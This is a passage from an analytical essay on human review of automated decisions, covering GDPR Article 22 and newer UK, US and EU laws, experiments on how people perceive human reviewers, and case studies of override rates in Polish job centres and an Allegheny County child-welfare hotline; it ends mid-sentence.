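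In 2019, Italy's Administrative Court of Lazio ruled, without relying on Article 22, that automation could play only an auxiliary role in public decisions and could never fully replace an inquiry by a human official. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes the software in the case, which the education ministry used to assign teachers to schools and which sent thousands of them to the wrong places. The court's principle is more demanding than the GDPR's. But an official who signs whatever the software produces may appear to satisfy it, so a court would still need a way to tell what the official contributes.

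### Newer tests of real involvement

Legislators have since tried other ways to define which decisions the law applies to. The table shows who each law covers, what the person can get and when the law applies.

| Law | Which decisions it covers | What the person can get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated | Human intervention, a chance to state her view and to contest | May 2018 |
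| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Those without "meaningful human involvement" | The same, plus information about the decision | 5 February 2026 |
| California | Those in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | An opt-out, or often an appeal to a human instead | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | Those that automated tools "materially influence" | Correction of wrong data, and human review in some cases | 1 January 2027, unless litigation delays it |
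| EU, AI Act Article 86 | Those based on the output of listed high-risk systems | An explanation of the system's role and of the decision | Depends on the high-risk rules |

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* puts the idea behind the European guidance into statute. A decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" further. Ministers can make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful. Such regulations would settle hard cases, but they could also allow a weak form of review to count.

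Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Act also moved the UK from a general ban on automated decisions, with exceptions, to a system that mostly permits them if there are safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the ICO published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026.

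The same Act sets separate standards for the police and the intelligence services. Police forces can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as practicable with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may then have a real reviewer without knowing it. For the intelligence services, a decision falls outside the rules on automation if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it, even if the officer who has that opportunity never uses it. Baum and Laux would call such an officer a switch, and she might well not count under the ordinary UK test.

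California's test is the most detailed of these. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The second requirement matters most for nominal review, because it concerns what the reviewer does and not just her position. An employee who understands the score and could reject it, but approves it without reading it, does not meet the definition. If she does meet it, the technology falls outside the rules, just as a decision with real human review falls outside Article 22.

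A business covered by the California rules must generally let people opt out of automated decisions, but it can often instead offer an appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the result. The rules do not apply to benefits agencies or courts, and the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold because a federal financial privacy statute covers it.

Colorado has avoided the word "solely". On 14 May 2026, its governor signed a law that repeals and replaces the state's AI Act of 2024, which will never take effect, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). A tool can materially influence a decision that a human makes, so a company should not be able to escape this law by adding a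 reviewer, which removes the incentive in the example of the two lenders.

But Colorado gives the people it covers less protection. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by EPIC, a privacy group critical of the change, describes limited rights to correct wrong information and to obtain human review and reconsideration in some cases. Many of the industries likely to use these tools are exempt, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce the requirements. Holland & Knight (2026) list special accommodations for insurers and creditors, among others. The Attorney General still has to write rules before the law takes effect, so the law's practical reach may change.

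The EU's AI Act deals with the human overseer and the person affected by a decision in separate places. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human can oversee them and can disregard or reverse an output. Biber points out that the draft warned of the tendency to over-rely on a machine, and the final version keeps that warning. These provisions help the overseer but give the person affected nothing to invoke.

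Article 86 of the final AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation, which the Commission's proposal lacked, as Metikoš complained in 2023. People can ask for a clear account of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly and adversely affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The listed systems include many used for credit scoring and public benefits. The article still applies when a human makes the final decision, so an applicant could learn that a reviewer relied on a score, but she would not gain a right to have a different person review the decision.

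These provisions are not yet fully usable. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit and benefits, so Article 14 will cover those uses from then. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it relies on that chapter's classification of high-risk systems, so it is doubtful how much people can use it before the postponed rules apply.

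### Reasons without a reviewer

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses a loan to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The lender does not have to provide a human to reconsider the refusal, and a computer can both make the decision and print the reasons.

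For the woman with the wrong income on her file, a specific reason may be more useful than a promise of intervention. If the notice reads "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", she knows what to check, and a payslip could then settle the matter. If she learned only that a member of staff had reviewed her application, she would know nothing about the error and might conclude that there was none. Reasons help much less when no form records the relevant fact. The German bank customer who was about to draw his pension needed somebody with the discretion to consider his severance payment.

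Other American rules do provide for some form of review. Credit bureaus must reinvestigate disputed records, and welfare claimants often have a right to a hearing, but neither protection comes from a general right to human intervention.

### How often review changes a result

A person deciding whether to appeal would like to know her chance of success, or at least the chance for people in her position. None of the rights in the table expressly entitles her to either figure. Under the GDPR, an organisation must disclose that it makes automated decisions, the logic involved and the consequences. The SCHUFA and Uber judgments do not require it to disclose how often staff reverse a result, though one could argue that "meaningful information" should include that rate. UK ministers could require this disclosure by regulation, since they can specify what the information given to people must include.

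Similar duties exist for other kinds of decision. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, most online platforms must publish how many complaints they receive about their moderation decisions and how many decisions they reverse. They may not resolve those complaints solely by automated means. US federal rules require many health insurers to publish the percentage of requests for advance approval of treatment that they grant after an appeal. Organisations that handle very large numbers of cases can evidently publish such figures.

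An overall figure would have the same weakness as the 6% notice. A breakdown by reason for reversal would be more useful, because an applicant could see how often staff change a result after someone sends a missing payslip. In the Uber case, the company's lack of figures on its contact with drivers counted against it, which gives other organisations a reason to keep such records. But figures that first appear in litigation come years too late to help someone who has thirty days to appeal.

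## Experiments and interviews on what people infer

People who do not know how often staff change automated results have to guess from what they can see, such as a signature, a job title or a sentence about human review. Many experiments have tested how people react to human involvement in automated decisions, but most measure how fair people think a process is or which of two processes they would choose, not whether they misjudge how often staff change results.

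A job applicant may prefer a human recruiter even if she knows exactly what the recruiter can do. She is misled only if she expects something the recruiter cannot or will not do. To detect this false expectation, researchers would have to describe the human's role as vaguely as real letters often do, but most experimenters have told participants plainly who decides. Their results are still useful because they show how people react to an accurate description.

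### Describing the reviewer accurately

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, compared a reviewer who studies every case with one who mostly follows the machine. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read three scenarios, in which the police decided whether to search everybody in a small area for weapons, a school board chose among applicants, and an immigration officer placed refugees where they were likely to find work.

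Chance determined which of four descriptions a participant read, and the same description applied to all three scenarios:

- *Human alone.* An official analyses the case material and decides.
- *Human always checks.* An algorithm analyses the material, and the official also analyses it in every case before deciding.
- *Human sometimes checks.* The decision usually rests on the algorithm alone. The official has discretion throughout but does a separate analysis only in some cases.
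- *Machine alone.* The algorithm decides, and the official cannot override it.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair) without knowing how any case had turned out. The average ratings were:

| Description | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human always checks | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
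| Human sometimes checks | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Machine alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

"Human sometimes checks" comes close to describing an official who can override results but seldom looks at them. It scored 0.36 points lower on perceived fairness than "human always checks". An agency whose staff rarely open the files might therefore gain about that much by telling the public that they study every one. This gain is small, a little under a quarter of the standard deviation that the researchers assumed for the ratings.

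In the policing scenario, the "machine alone" version still includes an officer, who collects the case material, runs the algorithm and receives its assessment but has no discretion over the searches. The Arkansas assessor who visited Dobbs was in roughly the same position. Participants were told plainly that the officer had no discretion, and still rated the procedure above the midpoint of the scale on average. Across the three scenarios, they rated "machine alone" 0.20 points below the version in which an official sometimes checks, a difference too small to detect reliably in the policing or refugee scenario alone. An agency that admitted its officials were powerless would apparently lose some goodwill but not provoke an outcry, at least among people who have nothing at stake.

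Participants also rated "human always checks" highest for expected accuracy. When the researchers adjusted for expected accuracy, it lost much of its fairness advantage over "human alone", but the low fairness rating of "machine alone" barely changed. People thus seem to have two reasons for wanting a human involved. One is a belief that a human and a machine together make fewer mistakes, which evidence could disprove. The other has little to do with mistakes. For example, someone may simply dislike being judged by a machine, which is not a misunderstanding.

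Participants did not always prefer a human decision-maker. In the policing scenario, an officer deciding alone scored almost exactly the same as the machine, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach think may reflect a loss of trust in the police. They also describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021) in which Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested few of the local officers were Black. People are unlikely to find an official's involvement reassuring if they expect the official to be prejudiced.

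Participants gave similar answers about whether they would want a procedure for themselves and whether they would want it for the public, but they were imagining both situations. They also all read an accurate description, so the experiment cannot show what they would have assumed if a letter had said only that "an officer reviews the result". In both mixed procedures, the official also had full legal power to overrule the algorithm.

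### Deciding, screening and supervising

Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of hiring systems and asked which one they would prefer to be evaluated by. Each person made eight choices. The researchers varied six features of the systems at random and independently of one another. This method, called a *conjoint experiment*, lets them estimate how much each feature adds to the chance that people choose a system.

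Involving a human added 27.2 percentage points compared with letting the AI decide alone. Cutting the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejects from 30% to 10% added about as much, at 28.5 points. The right to human review after a rejection added 15.6 points. An option to request a human from the start and a meaningful explanation each added about 13 points, and an independent audit for bias added 6.8 points.

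The figure for human involvement combines two arrangements that are very different for a rejected applicant. In the first, the AI makes suggestions and a human decides. In the second, the AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, so no human sees the applications the AI rejects. Yet respondents valued the two almost equally. Compared with AI alone, the first added 28.7 points and the second added 25.7. The human decision therefore kept about nine-tenths of its appeal when the AI screened applicants first. The difference between the two arrangements did not grow when the AI made more mistakes.

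This is a good hint, but only a hint, that people overestimate what a human decision-maker can do for them. Respondents may have expected to pass the screening, or cared mainly about who chooses among the remaining candidates. The label on the screen was also brief, and the main task did not ask them what they thought would happen to an application that the AI screened out.

Job seekers valued a human re-review no more when wrongful rejections were more common, but this finding is also hard to interpret. Statistically, any change in the value of re-review between error rates of 10% and 30% was limited to 3 percentage points in either direction. That counts against the idea that people want appeals only to undo mistakes. However, the researchers told respondents only that re-review was available, not how well it worked. Some may have doubted that an employer with such a poor system would run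 a good appeal. Others may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. Appeals in the experiment also cost nothing, unlike real ones.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested whether human oversight makes a lending decision seem fairer. They told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had refused. In half of the versions, the bank's process was fully automated. In the rest, a bank employee checked the algorithm's decision if its confidence was low. The versions also varied in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether Kim could contest it, and whether the loan was for a home or a holiday. Mentioning the employee made no detectable difference to how fair participants thought the procedure was, and a statistical comparison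 favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about seven to one. Exploratory tests suggested that participants thought the process slightly less consistent and more biased when the employee took part.

Several explanations could reconcile this with the job seekers' strong preference for a human. Wang and colleagues point out that their respondents learned who decides, whereas the bank employee only supervises. Kim also could not know whether the algorithm had been unsure enough about the application for the employee to see it. The lending experiment may also have been too small. Yurrita and colleagues planned their sample to detect a moderately large effect, but Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found a much smaller difference between a human who sometimes checks and no human discretion.

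The preference for a human may also depend on the outcome of the decision. *Thumbs Up or Down* reports eleven studies of consumers who received good or bad news from a company. They reacted less positively to a favourable decision if an algorithm had made it instead of a human, but the difference was smaller for unfavourable decisions. The paper's explanation is that people find it easier to take a favourable result as a reflection on themselves when it comes from a human. Everyone in the lending experiment read about a refusal, whereas the job seekers chose between systems before any decision. If the outcome explains why those two groups differed, the preference for a human is weakest among people whom a system has just refused, who are also the people with a reason to appeal.

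The same finding gives little support to the idea that a refused borrower will blame herself more if she thinks a careful officer studied her file. If that effect were strong, we would expect human refusals to provoke quite different reactions from automated ones. But the consumers were reacting to decisions in general, and might have judged themselves differently from how they judged the company.

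People do respond to a human whose role is substantial and clearly stated. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and another team asked 223 people to read about a city that wanted to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the algorithm's result led directly to a warning letter to the owner. In the other, a civil servant considered the result and used his own judgement to decide whether to send the letter. Participants thought the civil servant and the algorithm together were more able and more benevolent than the algorithm alone. Those who thought more highly of the decision-maker's ability and integrity also tended to find the process fairer.

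### What people expect a reviewer to do

Before running that experiment, the same researchers interviewed 21 people who rented out property to holidaymakers, 16 of them in the Netherlands or Spain. Each read a short news item about a system to help staff investigate reports of illegal rentals. The system was based on one that Amsterdam had proposed. Each person then talked about it for about an hour.

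Eight of the hosts thought that civil servants could correct the algorithm's errors, and eight thought that civil servants would be willing to consider the nuances of a case and fill in what the algorithm missed. Six complained that an algorithm could not take account of context or let owners argue. One host accepted that owners might lie but still wanted them to have "a chance to at least defend and argue". Another wanted to talk to somebody who could understand their fears, not a voice on the phone saying that something was wrong. Only three were interested in how humans had built the system or chosen its training data.

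The hosts expected a human reviewer to listen, notice errors and make allowances, though they were partly describing how a good process ought to work. Amsterdam had not yet put the system into use when the paper came out, so nobody could compare these expectations with how often its civil servants overruled the algorithm. The sample was also small and included some of the researchers' personal contacts.

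Some participants in the lending experiment had similar expectations. In their written comments, 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement, including people whose version of the story already included an employee. Forty-seven wanted applicants to be able to discuss their case with a human. Some saw humans as more flexible than algorithms and more likely to give way in a borderline case. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues attribute a very similar belief to the motorist at the clerk's counter. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* also cites earlier research that explained the preference for human decision-makers by a sense that they are easier to win over.

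But many comments favoured automated decisions. Thirty-nine participants thought that algorithms helped remove human bias, and 47 liked the speed of a process without humans. Some noted that a quick answer would let Kim look for other options. They have a sensible point about false hope, since a borrower who learns immediately that nobody at the bank will change the answer can go to another lender.

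Yurrita and colleagues also asked participants whether Kim could express views during the process and influence the outcome. This comes closer than a fairness rating to measuring a belief about intervention. Participants answered on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree):

| What Kim could do after the refusal | Could express views | Could influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
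| Object and send more information to the same system | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a different human for a new decision | −0.65 | −1.30 |

The chance to contest the decision made participants less pessimistic, but all the averages stayed below zero. Even when a new human would decide the case afresh, participants on average disagreed that Kim had influence over the result. They do not seem to routinely overestimate what a human reviewer will do. But the averages could hide a hopeful minority, and participants were judging a stranger's case. Someone whose own home depends on the loan may be more hopeful or more afraid.

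We also can't tell from the ratings whether the participants were right, because they did not estimate the chance that an appeal would succeed, and a fictional bank has no overturn rate to compare with their answers. If the bank reversed half of its refusals on appeal, their pessimism would be mistaken and might discourage people from making appeals they could win.

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that Wang and colleagues cite, most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, and about two in three would not want to apply for a job if the employer used AI to help choose among the candidates. The survey shows that many people want humans to decide, but not what they think the humans in existing systems do.

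### Review before or after the decision

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2023 conference poster by Xia, Tomaino and colleagues, reports two experiments on whether people prefer a human to check an algorithm's result before they hear it or only if they appeal. In one, 295 people imagined applying for a bank loan and chose between the two arrangements. They tended to prefer a check before they heard the result, which the researchers attribute to a dislike of algorithms.

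That preference is odd if people care only about getting the loan. Suppose, with invented figures, that an algorithm approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and refuses 300, and that a human reviewer would reverse one in ten approvals and one in ten refusals. If she reviews every application before decisions go out, 30 refused applicants gain a loan and 70 approved applicants lose theirs. If she reviews only appeals against refusals, up to 30 people gain a loan and nobody loses one. An applicant therefore has good reason to prefer review on appeal, unless appealing is difficult or slow.

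In the other experiment, the researchers told some of the 974 participants that a human revision could help an applicant but could also turn a favourable decision into an unfavourable one. This explanation shifted preferences towards the later appeal. Its effect depended on whether a human or an algorithm had made the first decision, but that interaction accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the answers.

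So some people had not considered what a human reviewer might do to them, and chose differently once somebody pointed it out. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that people choose differently when they better understand the human's role. But the participants' understanding was incomplete rather than false, and they were choosing between imaginary banks. Xia and colleagues also favour the later review, partly because it costs firms less, and the explanation on their poster leaves out the effort of appealing.

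An early check could also have a legal drawback for European applicants. Article 22 does not cover decisions that a human has genuinely reviewed beforehand, so an applicant who got the early check that most people in the first experiment seemed to want might lose the right to demand human intervention after a refusal.

People who appeal may care less about having a human reviewer than the laws on human intervention suggest. Participants thought the bank's procedure was much fairer when Kim could contest the refusal, whether Kim could object and send more information to the same system or have a different human make a new decision from the old information. The two kinds of appeal scored about the same on fairness, and participants were roughly as satisfied with either. An applicant with the wrong income on her file would probably do better with the chance to send more information. Exploratory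 results suggested, however, that participants thought the appeal to a human was more ethical.

According to Wang and colleagues, Lyons and colleagues (2022) similarly found that rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to who carried it out. But offering an appeal does not always make a process seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues report that Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) tested several designs for appeals against algorithmic decisions and found that none improved perceived fairness.

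### Wanting control and using it badly

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. According to Wang and colleagues, this held even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecast appreciably. People affected by automated decisions might similarly accept them if a human reviewer could alter the results only slightly. The evidence is far from showing this, however, because the participants made the adjustments themselves.

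In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) studied how much people like this control and how well they use it. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, used nine facts about each American high-school student to predict how that student had done in a maths test. Participants could take a prediction from an algorithm or another person, and knew the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the prediction as it stood, while the other could change it first.

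Participants who could not change the algorithm's predictions chose to use the algorithm 66% of the time. Those who could change them chose it 7 percentage points more often, but their changes raised the average error from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0. They were slightly less likely to intervene when a prediction was badly wrong (60% of the time) than when it was nearer the truth (64%), and they made smaller corrections to the worst predictions.

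When asked how often humans should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, the same participants gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They may have believed, wrongly in this case, that a human monitor catches serious errors. Or they may have been willing to accept slightly worse predictions in return for human control. Sele and Chugunova mention both possibilities but cannot tell them apart. The second would be a preference, which evidence about accuracy could not refute.

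The experiment probably makes human reviewers look worse than some of them are. The participants were amateurs, received no feedback on their accuracy, and had no information that the algorithm lacked. A loan officer who has just received a missing payslip does have such information. The participants also took the role of the reviewer rather than the person under review. The American students whose scores they predicted had no say in the predictions and were not affected by them.

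### From opinions to appeals

Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to contest a real refusal. The job seekers chose between descriptions of hiring systems, people imagining themselves as borrowers chose between banks, and the readers of Kim's story rated fairness. These choices and ratings may be poor guides to whether someone would file an appeal, keep phoning a powerless agent or miss a deadline.

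The hiring experiment shows some sign of this gap. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted that the practice was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. People who need a job may put up with a process they consider unfair, and people who need a benefit or a loan may do the same instead of appealing.

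The experiments also lack a real process to check participants' beliefs against, because the researchers either invented the systems or described how they worked. A real organisation has such a process, and it could send half of its refused applicants the usual letter, signed by a caseworker, and the other half the same letter with an accurate sentence about what the caseworker can change. Researchers would ask both groups how likely a different result was, compare their answers with the overturn rate, and count their appeals. If the groups held different beliefs but appealed equally often, at the same time and by the same route, the misleading signature would not have harmed applicants by affecting their appeals. If the extra sentence led more people to send the right document before the deadline, and some of them won, the usual letter would have been costing applicants money.

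## How often staff change an automated result

Poland's labour ministry counted how often staff changed the results of an automated system that job centres began using in 2014. A computer sorted unemployed people into three groups according to their "employment potential", and the group determined what help they could apply for. The counsellor who interviewed them could then change the group. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites ministry figures showing that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated systems, gives a similar early figure of just under 1%.

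### Polish job centres

A changed result could matter a great deal, because job centres had nothing to offer most people in the lowest-scoring group, which included about a third of unemployed people. The system had no appeal procedure, although AlgorithmWatch reports that many people complained through administrative law.

Counsellors had the authority to change a result, and 49.3% of them had done so at least once. But they had to type a justification for each change, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff feared trouble from their supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. They were also short of time. In 2014 each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and that December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

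The override rate nevertheless understates the counsellors' influence, because they also supplied most of the computer's information. Eight of the 24 items came from existing records, and counsellors filled in the rest during the interview. The ministry advised them to hide the list of possible answers so that people could not tailor what they said. Counsellors therefore had to fit people's answers into categories those people could not see. For example, the 22 listed obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" instead, or asked about health problems, which were on the list. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest group whatever the score, an override that would have taken away the person's access to help.

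Unemployed people who believed that the counsellor could affect the result were therefore right, but counsellors did so mainly during the interview. They seldom changed a result after the computer had produced it. We can't tell how often people who asked for a change got one, because the ministry's figure also includes people who were satisfied or never asked. Some people may have had no expectations. One interviewee told the researchers that the counsellor had simply started asking questions. The interviewee did not know what the groups were or which one the computer had chosen.

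The national rate also hides differences in how staff worked. According to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, many clerks treated the computer's result as final, others used it as part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted it to what the person expected. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have decided which data the system used.

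### What a reviewer needs

Real review requires authority, information, time and incentive. The Polish counsellors had the authority to change automated results, but they had little time and some reason to leave them alone.

Authority itself comes in degrees. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify human involvement with an idea from the theory of computation, in which a machine can put questions to an outside source called an oracle. The human takes the place of the oracle, and her answer counts as a real contribution only if different answers can lead to different results. They distinguish three set-ups:

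- *Trivial monitoring.* The person can stop the process or let it continue, but cannot otherwise affect the result.
- *Endpoint action.* The machine does its part and then asks the person for one real contribution, which settles the result.
- *Involved interaction.* The machine and the person go back and forth, and the person makes several real contributions along the way.

With trivial monitoring, a bank employee could stop a refusal from being sent but could not approve the loan. With an endpoint action, she could approve it. With involved interaction, she might also decide during the assessment whether a severance payment should count as income.

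Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five categories: faults in the machine, workflow, interface or person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable workplace demands. They think trivial monitoring is especially prone to human failings, because someone who mostly watches may get tired, trust the machine too much or lack the courage to stop it. An endpoint action depends on a single judgement, so a confusing screen or too little notice can ruin it. Involved interaction gives the person the most power, but many small contributions can look like serious engagement while barely affecting the result.

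A reviewer's role can also shrink in practice. Chiodo and colleagues think this happened at the banks that almost always followed SCHUFA's low credit scores, where an endpoint action became trivial monitoring. They believe involved interaction would have prevented this, but they did not test it. In Poland, staff answered most of the computer's questions and could change the result afterwards, but rarely did. The five categories of failure come from consultations with start-ups and from earlier research. They are a useful checklist for investigating a particular office, but they do not show how common each failure is.

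Blame also affects a reviewer's incentives. Chiodo and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controls. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The driver had been looking down, and the car first warned her 0.2 seconds before impact. She, not Uber, was held legally liable for failing to intervene. The Polish counsellors, by contrast, risked blame if they did intervene. If managers question only the results that staff change, a clerk is safest changing none, even when she is sure that one is wrong.

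### Reviewers who miss errors

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that reviewers would do much good even with real authority. Of the 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts he examined, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He objects that all three approaches assume people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, whereas most research suggests they cannot do so reliably.

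Much of the research Green cites concerns automation bias, in which people overlook problems that a system has not flagged and follow its wrong advice even when they have evidence against it. Training reduces this tendency but does not remove it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they were. People also reject good advice, as some of the students in Sele and Chugunova's prediction experiment did. Green thinks part of the problem is the task itself. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to pick out its bad predictions.

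Reviewers may get worse at noticing mistakes the longer they use an automated tool. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says his own research linked tools that give direct answers to growing reliance over time. People who had come to rely on such tools were less able to notice even obvious mistakes. If an agency's override rate falls over the years, the system may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking its results.

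Green's argument is most convincing for forecasts, because nobody yet knows the right answer and the reviewer may have little information that the algorithm lacks. We might expect reviewers to do better when they can easily check the answer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested such a case in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. They asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. They randomly varied whether the student deserved 8 or 2, and whether the teacher was told that a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the right mark.

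The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the right one, in points:

| Error in the original mark | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the original mark alone would be 3 points off. On average, the teachers corrected only about half of the error when the mark was too harsh, and less when it was too lenient, even when they thought a colleague had given the mark. When the mark was too harsh, the AI label made the remaining error 0.30 points (22%) larger, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When it was too lenient, the remaining error did not differ reliably between the labels, but that estimate was imprecise.

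Harsh errors are the ones that matter to someone who has been refused, and the experiment suggests that reviewers may defer to a machine slightly more when it makes them. But the teachers marked only one exercise, in a survey, and their marks affected no real student. The reason for the effect is also unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute it largely to the teachers' belief in the AI's ability, yet the teachers on average rated the human grader as more able, whether the mark was harsh or lenient.

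### Staff who worked around a fault

Green cites one study in which staff did catch many of an algorithm's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from official records. If the score for a child's risk of being taken into care was 18 or more, the screen marked the case for mandatory investigation. Staff then needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

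A technical fault created an experiment that the researchers could not ethically have set up. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the score was introduced. Most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, but some were wrong by enough to add or remove the mandatory mark.

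Staff investigated 66% of the cases marked for mandatory investigation, so they overrode the mark in about a third of them. They investigated 57% of the cases that the fault had marked by mistake. They also noticed scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. The results of these investigations supported their choices, because more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families investigated in that range.

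The staff had better information than many reviewers. They heard the call and could open the underlying records, which still contained the family history that the faulty calculation had missed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether people hired later, who have always worked with the score, would do as well. Because the researchers studied past decisions, they could not test which of these conditions explained how well the staff did.

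Staff were also well placed to catch these errors, because they could look up facts that the computer lacked. The study is less informative about a model that has the right facts but weighs them badly, because it treats the model's recalculated score as correct.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, there was no clear sign that they investigated fewer families when the score was too high. They still investigated more than half of the families that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory. Many of their best corrections led to an investigation that the displayed score had not called for, rather than the leniency a parent might hope for from a person. These corrections may have protected children, who are decision subjects too.

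### One override rate, three different offices

Allegheny's staff overrode about a third of the mandatory marks, while the Polish counsellors changed one result in 170. These rates alone do not establish that review was real in Allegheny and nominal in Poland.

Suppose that a computer decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 of them wrong, and that staff change 1% of the results. They make 100 changes, so even if every change is right, they correct at most 20% of the errors. But if the computer made only 100 errors, the same 100 changes could correct all of them. The table compares three invented offices, all with an override rate of 1%:

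| Office | Computer's errors | Errors that staff correct | Correct results that staff spoil | Errors left | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled but overloaded staff | 500 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 20% |
| Staff who change results at random | 500 | 5 | 95 | 590 | 1% |
| Skilled staff and an accurate computer | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The relationship is easy to write down. Let *e* be the share of results that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong results that staff change, and *f* the share of correct results that they change. The override rate *r* is then

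*r* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Someone with the wrong income on her file wants to know *d*, the chance that staff will catch the error. She cannot work out *d* if the organisation publishes only *r*.

She can set an upper limit on *d* if she has some idea of how often the computer is wrong, because *d* cannot be larger than *r* divided by *e*. With Poland's rate of 0.58%, counsellors could have corrected more than half of the errors only if the computer had put fewer than about 1.2% of people in the wrong group. Such accuracy is hard to believe of a system in which staff recorded homelessness as "too much competition" during interviews lasting a few minutes. The Polish figure is therefore fairly good evidence that review after the result was largely nominal. However, counsellors may have prevented some errors through the answers they chose, and there is no agreed way to measure a person's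 true employment potential.

Staff who rarely change an automated result may still have considerable influence overall. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) showed on a standard machine-learning dataset that a reviewer who can change only a limited number of recommendations can still significantly affect a system's results.

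An organisation that wanted to know whether its low rate reflected an accurate computer or inattentive staff could collect four kinds of data:

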